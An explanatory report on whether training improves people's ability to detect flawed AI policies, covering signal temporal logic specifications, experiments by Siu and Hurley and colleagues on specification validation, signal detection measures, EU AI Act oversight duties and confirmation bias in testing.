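# Can training overseers improve their detection of flawed AI policies?

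## What must an overseer do to detect a flawed AI policy?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch or check what an AI system does, with the power to stop or correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its success by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. An overseer is someone who must judge whether a system's behaviour is acceptable and who can reject it.

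An overseer may have to judge a single output, such as a diagnosis, or approve a policy, which is the rule that determines what the system does in each situation. Engineers may write a policy by hand, or a system may learn it from data. A policy is flawed if following it faithfully causes harm in some situation. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the shortest route will do well on most trips but drive through a playground on others.

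People miss such flaws, and training is an obvious remedy. Few experiments have directly tested training people to find flaws in AI policies, though there is much more research on teaching people to check proofs, program code, research papers and AI advice. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is, and it prevents harm only if the overseer has an effective way to intervene. Training changes only the overseer's capability, so it can solve only part of the problem.

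### Policies, specifications and trajectories

Many modern policies are neural networks, and a person can learn little about a network's future behaviour by reading the numbers inside it. One alternative is to give the overseer a specification, a precise written statement of which behaviours the system may show. Engineers can write a specification first and build the system to obey it, or an algorithm can infer one from examples of behaviour.

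A specification permits some trajectories and rules out others. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as every position and move of a robot from start to finish. Two experiments from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) and *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), use a specification in place of the policy. The agent may follow any trajectory the specification permits, and the reviewer does not know which one it will choose. Siu and colleagues therefore count a specification as valid only if every trajectory it permits wins the game.

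Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the behaviour that the specification permits is what people want. Hurley and colleagues take this distinction from a software engineering standard and note that some specialists define validation differently or doubt that the two activities are separate. Computers can do much of the verification by simulation or mathematical proof, but validation needs a person because it compares the specification with an intention that nobody has fully written down. Mistakes in validation are serious. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Hurley and colleagues quote, traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in carrying them out.

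### "Always" and "eventually"

Both experiments use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must hold always, or at some point, within given time limits. *Guided by Stars* (2025) credits the language to work by Maler and Nickovic in 2004. Its simplest statements compare a measured quantity with a number, as in "distance to the opponent > 1". At any given moment such a statement is either true or false. "And", "or" and "not" combine statements, and two operators add time:

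- **F[a,b]**, "eventually" (the F stands for "finally"): the statement holds at one moment or more between *a* and *b* steps from now.
- **G[a,b]**, "always" (the G stands for "globally"): the statement holds at every moment between *a* and *b* steps from now.

Neither operator restricts anything outside its time limits. That is easy to forget, since "always" in ordinary English has no expiry date.

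*ReasonSTL* (2026) defines "always" (G) in terms of "eventually" (F), so that G[a,b] φ is the same as not-F[a,b] not-φ for any statement φ. For example, saying that the agent is always safe between steps 0 and 10 means that it is never unsafe between those steps, so a single unsafe moment makes the statement false.

The operators can be nested, and their order changes the meaning. For a robot that needs to recharge, G[0,20] F[0,5] (at the charger) means that for every step up to 20, the robot must be at the charger at that step or at one of the next five. F[0,20] G[0,5] (at the charger) means that at some step up to 20, the robot must begin a stay of six consecutive steps. The first formula allows short visits if they are frequent enough, while the second requires only one long stay.

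### A specification that permits a loss

The game in Hurley and colleagues' experiment is simple enough to work through by hand. An agent moves on a grid. It wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of an opponent, who stands still. Suppose a reviewer receives this specification:

F[0,30] (at the goal) **and** G[0,10] (distance to the opponent > 1)

The agent reaches the goal within 30 steps and stays more than one space from the opponent during steps 0 to 10.

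The example now includes a map. The agent starts on square 0 of a long row, the goal is square 20 of the same row, and the opponent stands on square 13. There are free rows above. The agent moves one square per step. If it comes too close to the opponent, it loses the game but can keep moving. In one trajectory, the agent moves straight along the row, goes around the opponent at the last moment, and continues to the goal.

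| Step | Agent's position | Distance to opponent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Square 0 | 13 | Distance rule applies, and the agent obeys it |
| 10 | Square 10 | 3 | Last step to which the distance rule applies |
| 11 | Square 11 | 2 | Still safe, though no rule requires it |
| 12 | Square 12 | 1 | The agent loses |
| 22 | Square 20, the goal | 7 | The agent meets the goal rule with eight steps to spare |

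This trajectory meets the whole specification, because the agent reaches the goal before step 30 and stays at least three spaces from the opponent during steps 0 to 10. But the agent loses the game at step 12. A program that checks trajectories against the specification would correctly pass this one, so only validation can find the flaw, which is in the specification itself.

A single permitted trajectory that loses is enough to show that a specification is invalid, because a valid specification is one under which *every* permitted trajectory wins. Hurley and colleagues describe producing a losing trajectory as effectively a proof by contradiction.

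Winning trajectories cannot prove that a specification is sound. On this map the agent could leave its row at any square from 0 to 11, climb two rows, pass over the opponent at a distance of two, and come down at the goal after 24 steps. The specification permits all twelve of these trajectories and they all win, yet it is still flawed. A reviewer could not settle the question by drawing more. If the agent can stand still or move in four directions, there are 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves, about 9 × 10²⁰, before walls and rules exclude any. A large random sample of permitted trajectories could at least suggest that losing ones are rare, but the few that a reviewer thinks of are not chosen at random. People who set out to reach the goal will tend to draw routes that reach it safely.

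To show that a specification is sound, the reviewer has to reason about all the trajectories at once. If the distance rule instead ran from step 0 to step 30, every permitted trajectory would reach the goal in time and stay clear of the opponent throughout, which is what winning means. The reviewer could approve this version without drawing anything.

A specification can also permit no trajectories at all, as it would if the goal rule set a deadline of 10 steps when the goal was still 20 squares away. "Every permitted trajectory wins" would then be true by strict logic, because no permitted trajectory loses. Such a specification is still useless, and Siu and colleagues class it as invalid and give it a separate answer option.

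So the overseer's job is mostly to search for gaps. Siu and colleagues point out that a reviewer must consider both safety (the agent avoids harm) and liveness (the agent gets its task done). In the example, the goal rule covers liveness for the whole game, but the distance rule covers safety for only the first third. A reviewer who compares the time limits with the winning conditions will notice the safety gap from steps 11 to 30, and can then try to build a trajectory that goes wrong there. Finally, the reviewer must check that trajectory against every rule, because a losing trajectory is not evidence of a flaw if the rules would stop the agent from following it.

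This is also a different skill from reading the notation. Siu and colleagues observe that people in earlier studies of formal logic judged whether one given trajectory satisfied a formula. Validation requires them to judge what follows from the formula across all trajectories. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends STL partly because its expressions convert easily into natural language. The example above converts very easily, but its flaw remains after translation. The specifications in the experiments are also harder than that example. Those used by Hurley and colleagues contain between 43 and 97 symbols. In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants choosing among three answers were right 45% of the time on somewhat shorter specifications.

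### Measuring detection

A reviewer who rejects every policy will catch every flawed one, so a fair test of detection has to include sound policies too. It must measure both the hit rate, which is the share of flawed policies that the reviewer calls flawed, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound policies that the reviewer calls flawed.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, uses these two rates to separate a reviewer's ability to distinguish flawed cases from sound ones from their general tendency to suspect flaws. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose it as the framework for studying AI overseers in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of trouble, which is stronger on average for flawed cases than for sound ones, though the two ranges overlap. The reviewer says "flawed"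 when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions left by flawed and sound cases. Response bias is the reviewer's general readiness to say "flawed", which depends on the threshold.

The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who cannot tell flawed from sound has equal hit and false-alarm rates and so a d′ of 0. A common measure of response bias is *c*, which is minus the average of the same two z values. A positive *c* means that the reviewer is reluctant to say "flawed", and a negative *c* means that the reviewer is quick to say it.

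Suppose a reviewer takes a course, with tests before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 45% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.253 | 0.674 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.524 | −0.126 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.14 | −0.27 |

The reviewer now catches 15 more flaws in every hundred, but false alarms have risen by the same amount and d′ has barely changed. The reviewer has become more suspicious but is hardly better at telling flawed cases from sound ones. If half the test cases are flawed, the reviewer is right 65% of the time on both occasions. A hit rate of 75% with false alarms still at 30% would be a real improvement, with a d′ of about 1.20.

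An experiment that tested the reviewer only on flawed policies would have shown the increase in flaws caught but not the increase in sound policies wrongly rejected. The extra suspicion also leads to more wrongful rejections when flaws are rare. Among 1,000 policies of which 100 are flawed, this reviewer would catch 75 flawed policies after the course, up from 60, and would wrongly reject 405 sound ones, up from 270.

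An organisation may still want more suspicious reviewers if a missed flaw could kill someone and a false alarm takes an hour of a colleague's time. But it could probably get them by telling people to reject more readily, which is much cheaper than a course.

The simple formula for this measure assumes that impressions of flawed and sound cases vary equally, and it does not work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The measure is also unreliable when there are few cases. If a reviewer sees only five flawed policies, one different answer changes the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

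### Comparing trained and untrained people

Studies of training usually compare groups and report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). It is usually written as *d*, or as *g* when corrected for small samples. Both are different from d′. If trained reviewers average 70% and untrained ones 62%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average trained person does better than about 69% of untrained people.

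Hurley and colleagues report a *d* of 0.86 for reviewers who did none of the study's special exercises. That is a large effect by the usual convention, but it shows only that these reviewers did better than random guessing and does not measure the benefit of the exercises.

How far the test differs from the training also matters. Transfer means applying what someone has learned to cases unlike those in the lessons. For someone trained on the grid game, a new map or a different time limit would test near transfer. Finding the flaw in a hospital robot's rules, or in a bank's plain-English policy for automatic loan decisions, would test far transfer. An overseer's real work will rarely resemble the training cases closely, so a gain that appears only on near-identical problems has limited value.

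### The legal duty to train overseers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products that fall under EU safety rules. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the text of the article.

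Article 14 requires providers, who develop the systems, to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, monitor them for anomalies and override them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that courts and regulators will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

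Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, changed the dates on which Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

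The same law weakened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Under the new text, they must "take measures to support" AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Articles 14 and 26 do not specify what the training must contain or how many flaws a trained overseer should catch. Article 14 also concerns systems in use, so it fits the person who monitors outputs better than the person who reviews a policy before deployment. The technical standards that accompany the Act may add detail, but they are late, which is one reason the dates moved. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk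 systems had appeared by then, which covered quality management.

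## How well do people detect flawed policies without special training?

In 2023 Siu, Leahy and Mann published what was, to their knowledge, the first experiment on this question to include people with no background in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. They recruited 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and by emailing formal methods research groups. All participants received some instruction, which covered the rules of the game and STL notation and included practice questions with feedback.

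The game was capture the flag on a grid. Blue agents had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60, each with a starting map and a specification. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no trajectory could satisfy it, or invalid because it permitted a loss.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for every correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score, so they had some incentive to answer correctly.

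On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would average 33%, but half the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would average 50%.

The score somewhat understates detection. Participants who rejected a flawed specification but gave the wrong one of the two reasons got no credit, although in practice they would have stopped the policy.

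### A tendency to approve

Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications (*d* = 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that permitted a loss (*d* = −1.12). Both effects are large. Siu and colleagues call this pattern affirmation bias, a tendency to confirm that a specification is valid whether or not it is.

In signal detection theory, this is a response bias, so good scores on valid specifications are weak evidence that people understood them. The bias also makes people more likely to approve systems that can fail, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

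Siu and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers may have been satisficing, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. In that case, they would approve a policy once they found one winning plan. Alternatively, people may find negative cases harder to think about and avoid the effort, as psychologists have found in other settings. The experiment recorded people's answers but not the trajectories they considered, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for training because satisficers need to learn how to search for a losing trajectory, while people who merely lean towards "yes" might need only a warning.

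### English text was no easier than formulas

Participants saw specifications in three formats: the raw formula, a decision tree, and indented English text with each condition on its own line. Format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text and some said that unfamiliar symbols had held them back.

Complexity made no significant difference either, although errors rose slightly as specifications grew. The range was narrow, from 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the specifications were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system", so the result is little evidence of how people would cope with long ones.

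If notation had been the main obstacle, the English version should have removed much of the difficulty. People seem to struggle mostly to work out what the rules imply, and older research on people who already knew a formal language supports this.

### How people reason from formal rules

In the 1990s a British group ran four experiments with Z, a formal notation for describing software. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot report in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* that all 120 participants had some knowledge of Z and training in logic, and had used Z for an average of 4.6 years. One experiment tested reasoning with "if ... then" rules. In one task, a specification stated that if a reactor's cooler was above its maximum temperature, then the reactor's status was not OK. Participants were told that the status was not OK and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows,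 because the status could be not OK for other reasons, but people may be tempted to conclude that the temperature was too high.

Participants were right 85% of the time on if-then problems. They were right 98% of the time when the "if" part was true and they only had to conclude the "then" part. They did worst, at 73%, when the "if" part was false, where the mistake was to conclude that the "then" part must be false too. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with the rule "if the battery is low, the robot returns to its dock" by assuming that a robot with a full battery will stay at work. Under this rule, the robot could return to the dock at any time and never finish the job.

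Everyday knowledge also affected the answers. In this experiment people did better with realistic subjects such as reactors and libraries (90%) than with colours and shapes (79%), but on many tasks in the other three experiments the abstract version was easier. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, concluded from earlier experiments that people often depart from logic when they read formal specifications and rely on rules of thumb. These rules work when the specification matches what a reader expects of the world, but a flawed specification doesn't match those expectations.

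Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, report more favourable results for Z. They tested 25 students in the last third of a course on the language, and 89% of answers about its symbols were correct. The figure fell to 79% for "if ... then" rules, 66% when one such rule was nested inside another, and 63% for incomplete operations, where the conditions did not cover every situation. That last task is the closest of the four to validation, because the reader has to notice what a rule leaves out.

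### Misconceptions about temporal logic

Some errors come from wrong beliefs about what the operators mean. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such errors for linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL without numerical time limits. LTL has the same "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), and adds X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had seen LTL before translated formulas into English and English into formulas. The students got just under a quarter of the translations into English wrong, and the researchers 15%. For translations into formulas, the error rates were 47% and 28%.

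One common misconception concerns "until". The formula

docked U charged

means that the battery will be charged at some point and that the robot stays docked up to then. Many readers miss the first half and think that the robot could stay docked forever with a flat battery. About half of one class of 57 students made this mistake at least once, as did 9 of 11 students in a later round and two of the researchers. A reviewer who holds this belief will see a losing trajectory that the specification in fact rules out, and will raise a false alarm.

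Another is to read in an "always" that nobody wrote. The surveys included the formula

red → X(X(X(red)))

which means that if the light is red at the first step, it will be red three steps later. It places no restriction on lights that turn red afterwards. Four researchers nevertheless took it as a rule for the whole sequence, which would need a G in front. This misreading hides flaws. A reviewer who makes it would approve "obstacle → X(stop)" for a vehicle, although the rule covers only an obstacle that is there at the start.

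Experts make such mistakes when they write specifications, too. In a follow-up, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked people to express "red is on exactly once". Fourteen people, including some from a research symposium on temporal logic, wrote

F(red ∧ X(G(¬red)))

This formula requires the light to be red at some step and never again after that, but it allows the light to be red earlier. A correct version is (¬red) U (red ∧ X(G(¬red))), which also requires that the light not be red before that step.

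One result from the 2022 surveys fits the idea that people stop at the first example that works. The formula G(red → (X(¬red) ∧ X(X(red)))) means that whenever the light is red, it is off at the next step and red again at the one after. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the error if they had also had to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it.

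Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of these surveys in which people judged whether a single sequence satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, as expected with two possible answers and participants who knew LTL. But right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every condition except one, in which the sequence did not satisfy the formula.

### What expertise added

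Of the 62 participants in the 2023 experiment, 13 counted as familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity was weakly associated with higher scores (the rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that familiarity and scores ranked participants in the same order). The familiar and unfamiliar groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose each of the three answers, so there was no clear sign that the familiar group was less inclined to approve. But with only 13 people in that group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

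People familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. People unfamiliar with these methods were slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the difference was too small to be useful (*d* = 0.12). The familiar group's confidence would be a problem for an organisation that seeks second opinions only on doubtful cases, because its experts would rarely report doubt.

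Experience seems to help more when the task is a single logical step. In the Z experiment on "if ... then" rules, accuracy correlated with years of using Z (0.41) and with self-rated expertise (0.45). According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter's wider research found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training, and that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. This suggests that a short course may not be enough to prepare overseers.

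Formal methods experts may also have had little practice at this task. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts seldom check specifications by hand, and that people trained in auditing or quality assurance, whose work is to find rule violations, might do better. The study did not test these people separately.

### Claims of interpretability that nobody tested

The 2023 result mattered because many researchers had assumed the opposite. Siu and colleagues searched for papers published between 2012 and 2022 that linked temporal logic to interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that claimed people could understand the specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Three cited social science research in support but did not build the findings into their methods. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse precise meaning with meaning that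 people can grasp.

The same laboratory later looked at explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, began with 18,254 papers and kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested their method on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

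The true share of papers that tested their methods with people is probably well above 0.7%. The search looked for "user" or "human" next to words such as "test", "experiment" and "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper that described its experiment only as a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But an earlier survey they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, found user evaluations in one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences.

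Many of the tests were also poor. Suh and colleagues found that in many of them, participants were only asked whether they thought a method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly bad. Opinions are a weak substitute for performance, as the 2023 experiment shows. Its participants liked the English text but were no more accurate with it.

### Tests since 2023

People did better at reading temporal logic in later studies, though mostly on easier tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, a 2025 paper, people without training in logic did well at reading and writing short temporal-logic queries about how a driving agent behaves. However, some ignored the constraints in a query, and a query is only a request for examples of a behaviour, which falls short of validation.

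*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) offers some evidence that format can matter after all. Its 25 online participants, all with science or engineering backgrounds, were faster and more accurate when a robot's instructions were split into levels. But the analysis excluded people who scored poorly on the objective questions, so it provides little evidence about the reviewers who most need help. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated software specifications on how well they captured the programs' purpose and helped the students understand the programs, which is again a measure of opinion.

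In the closest successor to the 2023 experiment, by Hurley and colleagues, participants averaged 65%, with no significant difference between those who did special exercises and those who did not. The two experiments used different games and specifications, so the rise from 45% is not evidence that people have become better at the task.

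## What happened when training was tested on policy review?

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve policy review with active learning, a teaching method in which learners do something with the material instead of only reading or hearing it. (Machine learning has an unrelated method of the same name.) They made reviewers build example trajectories before giving a verdict. As far as they knew, nobody had previously applied research on human learning to validating formal specifications.

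Most of the 55 participants came from a pool of public volunteers, and the researchers emailed a few others who knew formal methods. Everyone watched short videos, worked through a tutorial on the game and the notation, answered comprehension questions, and practised on validation problems. Each person then judged ten specifications, each paired with a map, as valid or invalid. Participants earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

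The specifications used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY instead of symbols. They restricted the agent's grid coordinates and did not mention its distance from the goal or the opponent, because the researchers thought distance rules would make the task trivial. Participants therefore had to work out from the map where each rule let the agent go and whether it would be safe there.

### What each group had to do

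Participants worked under one of three conditions:

- **The control group** gave a verdict without showing any work. They had scratch paper, so some may have sketched trajectories anyway.
- **The unchecked group** had to draw trajectories in the game before answering. "Valid" required three trajectories that obeyed the specification and won, while "invalid" required one that obeyed it and lost. Nobody told these participants whether their trajectories obeyed the specification.
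- **The checked group** had the same task, but software compared each trajectory with the specification and rejected any that broke it. After three rejections in a row, a participant could give up and guess.

In the earlier example, the software would accept the path that comes too close to the opponent at step 12 and then continues to the goal. It would reject a path that ended beside the opponent, because never reaching the goal breaks the goal rule.

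### Twice the time for similar accuracy

| | Control | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Excluded for giving up | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Standard deviation | 13 points | 16 points | 16 points |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out four people who thought aloud during the task and whose results the researchers did not analyse with the rest. The averages also leave out the eight people who gave up.

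All three groups did significantly better than chance. The two groups that drew trajectories took about twice as long as the control group, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The exercises also did not clearly help people recognise their own mistakes. In every group, participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, though the unchecked group came closest to a significant difference in confidence. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most real uses.

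The overall average of 65% is 20 points higher than the 45% in the 2023 experiment by Siu and colleagues, but participants in 2023 chose among three answers. Choosing between two answers instead of three raises the expected score from random guessing by 17 points.

### How much the null result rules out

The checked group scored five points higher than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +16 points. The data are therefore compatible with a small harm, no effect, or a gain large enough to justify the extra time. Combining the two trajectory groups narrows the interval only slightly, to between −5 and +14 points.

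An experiment of this size would detect a true gain of five points only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take about 140 people in each group.

The test was also short, with only ten questions. If everyone had the same ability and a 65% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is what Hurley and colleagues observed. A ten-question score is therefore a poor measure of one person's ability. Accuracy had no significant link with education or familiarity with formal methods, but this is weak evidence that expertise does not matter, because the scores were so noisy and only seven participants rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale.

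The scoring may have lowered the checked group's average. Participants who gave up on a question still made a guess, but the researchers marked these guesses as wrong, while a lucky guess in the control group counted as right. The rule affected only eight of the checked group's 160 answers. If half of those guesses were right, crediting them would raise the group's average by one to three points.

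The exclusions may have favoured the control group. After the experiment, the researchers removed people who had answered too quickly. In the trajectory groups, they also removed people who had repeatedly drawn nonsense or given up. These exclusions removed nearly a quarter of the control group but only one person from the checked group. If all the excluded people had scored 50%, including them would widen the gap between these two groups from five points to about seven.

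The paper also contains a statistical error. The researchers compared accuracy across the groups using an F test, which measures the variation between group averages relative to the variation within groups. The published paper and the preprint by Hurley and colleagues both report F(2,42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453. An F of 0.0804 would give a p of 0.92, whereas 0.804 would give 0.45, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The 42 in brackets also implies 45 participants, but the group sizes and exclusions leave 43. Recalculating from the rounded averages for 43 people gives an F of about 0.4 and a p of about 0.66. All these p values are far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

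### An exercise during the test

The experiment measured how an exercise affected people's answers while they were doing it. Training should leave people better at reviewing after the exercise is over, but nobody took a later test without the trajectory tool. The control group had received the same tutorial and practice problems as everyone else, so the experiment tested the effect of adding one exercise to a short course and doesn't show whether the course itself helped.

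If participants had been learning as they went, they should have done better on later questions, but a question's place in the sequence did not significantly predict accuracy. This is a rough measure of learning, and the analysis pooled all the groups, so it could have missed an improvement in one of them.

Even the checked group learned from the software only whether a trajectory obeyed the specification, not whether their verdict was right. Someone reviewing a flawed specification could draw three winning trajectories, see the software accept all three, and answer "valid" without ever learning of the mistake. The accepted trajectories might even have made them more confident in the wrong answer.

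The check also could prevent only false alarms, not missed flaws. A sound specification permits no losing trajectory, so participants who wanted to reject a sound specification could never draw the required evidence, and the software should have blocked every attempt. Participants could still approve a flawed specification, because it can permit many winning trajectories.

Hurley and colleagues point out that the experiment took place in one session, while much of the research that finds strong effects of active learning covers a semester or more. They also suggest that the exercises may have helped people with little experience of science and engineering. In the control group, more experienced people tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.60), and this correlation seemed weaker in the trajectory groups. However, the control group's correlation was not significant after correction for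 multiple tests, and the group had too few inexperienced people to test whether the exercises helped them.

Feedback seemed to make the work less frustrating. Fourteen participants said afterwards that the task was confusing or frustrating. Eight of them had drawn trajectories without feedback, five were in the control group, and only one had drawn trajectories with feedback.

### Building trajectories that win

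The trajectories give some idea of why people missed flaws. In the unchecked group, 34% of trajectories broke the specification, although participants were told to obey it and always could have. Some were one step outside a time limit, some left whole parts of the specification unmet, and others were too short to mean anything.

For sound specifications, right answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with trajectories that obeyed the rules. This fits the theory that people who misread the rules also give the wrong verdict, but the result was nearly guaranteed by logic. No trajectory can both obey a sound specification and lose, so anyone who called a sound specification invalid had to support the answer with a faulty trajectory.

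The pattern reversed for flawed specifications, where wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with trajectories that obeyed the rules. Participants who approved a flawed specification had to submit three winning trajectories, and they often built them correctly. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but did not find the permitted trajectory that lost.

Some correct answers also rested on faulty evidence. People who correctly answered "invalid" more often supported that answer with a trajectory that the specification forbids. In practice, such a reviewer would stop a flawed policy but send the engineers to fix a nonexistent problem.

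These results fit the explanation Siu and colleagues proposed in 2023, that reviewers stop looking once they find one plan that works. The exercise may even have encouraged this. Participants had to draw three winning trajectories before they could answer "valid," but these don't show that the other trajectories also win. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing trajectories focused participants on a small part of what the specification allowed.

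The evidence is inconclusive, because the submitted trajectories don't show everything people considered. A participant may have searched hard for a losing trajectory, failed, and only then drawn three winning ones. Losing trajectories may also be harder to build correctly, since they have to exploit a gap in the rules. In addition, the strong tendency to approve seen in 2023 did not clearly reappear in the overall scores in 2024, when a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly.

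One participant described a different approach, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and "trying to get tagged" and check whether the rules would stop it. If they would, the participant then only had to check whether the robot could reach the goal in time.

In the earlier example, this method finds the flaw quickly, because a robot trying to get caught will wait until the distance rule lapses after step 10 and then walk up to the opponent. The second half of the method needs more care. Showing that the robot *can* reach the goal in time is another search for a winning trajectory, so the reviewer should instead imagine a lazy robot that will reach the goal only if the rules force it to.

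Five other participants also mentioned both safety and reaching the goal. These comments are anecdotes, and the paper does not link them to scores.

### The same habit in software testing

Research on software testing offers stronger evidence that people look for cases that work. Suppose a form should accept ages from 18 to 65. Entering 30 is a positive test, which checks that the program works with valid input. Entering 17, −1 or a word tests whether the program mishandles invalid input.

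The review *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* reports that testers run about four times as many positive tests as challenging ones. In two experiments in the 1994 paper *Why software testing is sometimes ineffective*, people with different levels of expertise mostly tested only what the specification said the software should do. Greater expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this habit. The habit is a serious problem for policy review, where the flaw is often in a situation the specification does not mention.

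*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined an experiment from Oulu, Finland, with three replications. Testers again designed more tests that agreed with the specification than tests that contradicted it, and time pressure made the imbalance worse. Interviews with twelve testers in *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior* also suggest that time pressure has this effect, and that experience encourages people to look for failures.

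More time may therefore be necessary for good reviewing, but it is probably not enough. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' trajectory groups took twice as long as the control group but were not clearly more accurate. They spent much of that time drawing trajectories, and whenever they answered "valid", the trajectories they had to draw were positive tests.

### Making people consider the other answer

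If people look mainly for confirmation, a reviewer might do better after seeing the case for the opposite verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a version of this idea on people judging an AI system's answers. In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the system, an OpenAI language model from 2023, was right most of the time but not always. Before the experiment, when asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

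Participants first answered alone. Half then read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, and everyone could question the model freely before giving a final answer. Those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other group's. They finished at 73%, and the other group finished at 69%. Accepting the model's original answer every time would have scored 75%.

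The arguments seem mostly to have made people more sceptical. Those who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and there was no significant sign that they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their final probability estimates were also less accurate overall. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than an increase in sensitivity.

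The conversations give some support to more active searching. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time, so the participant may have needed no special skill.

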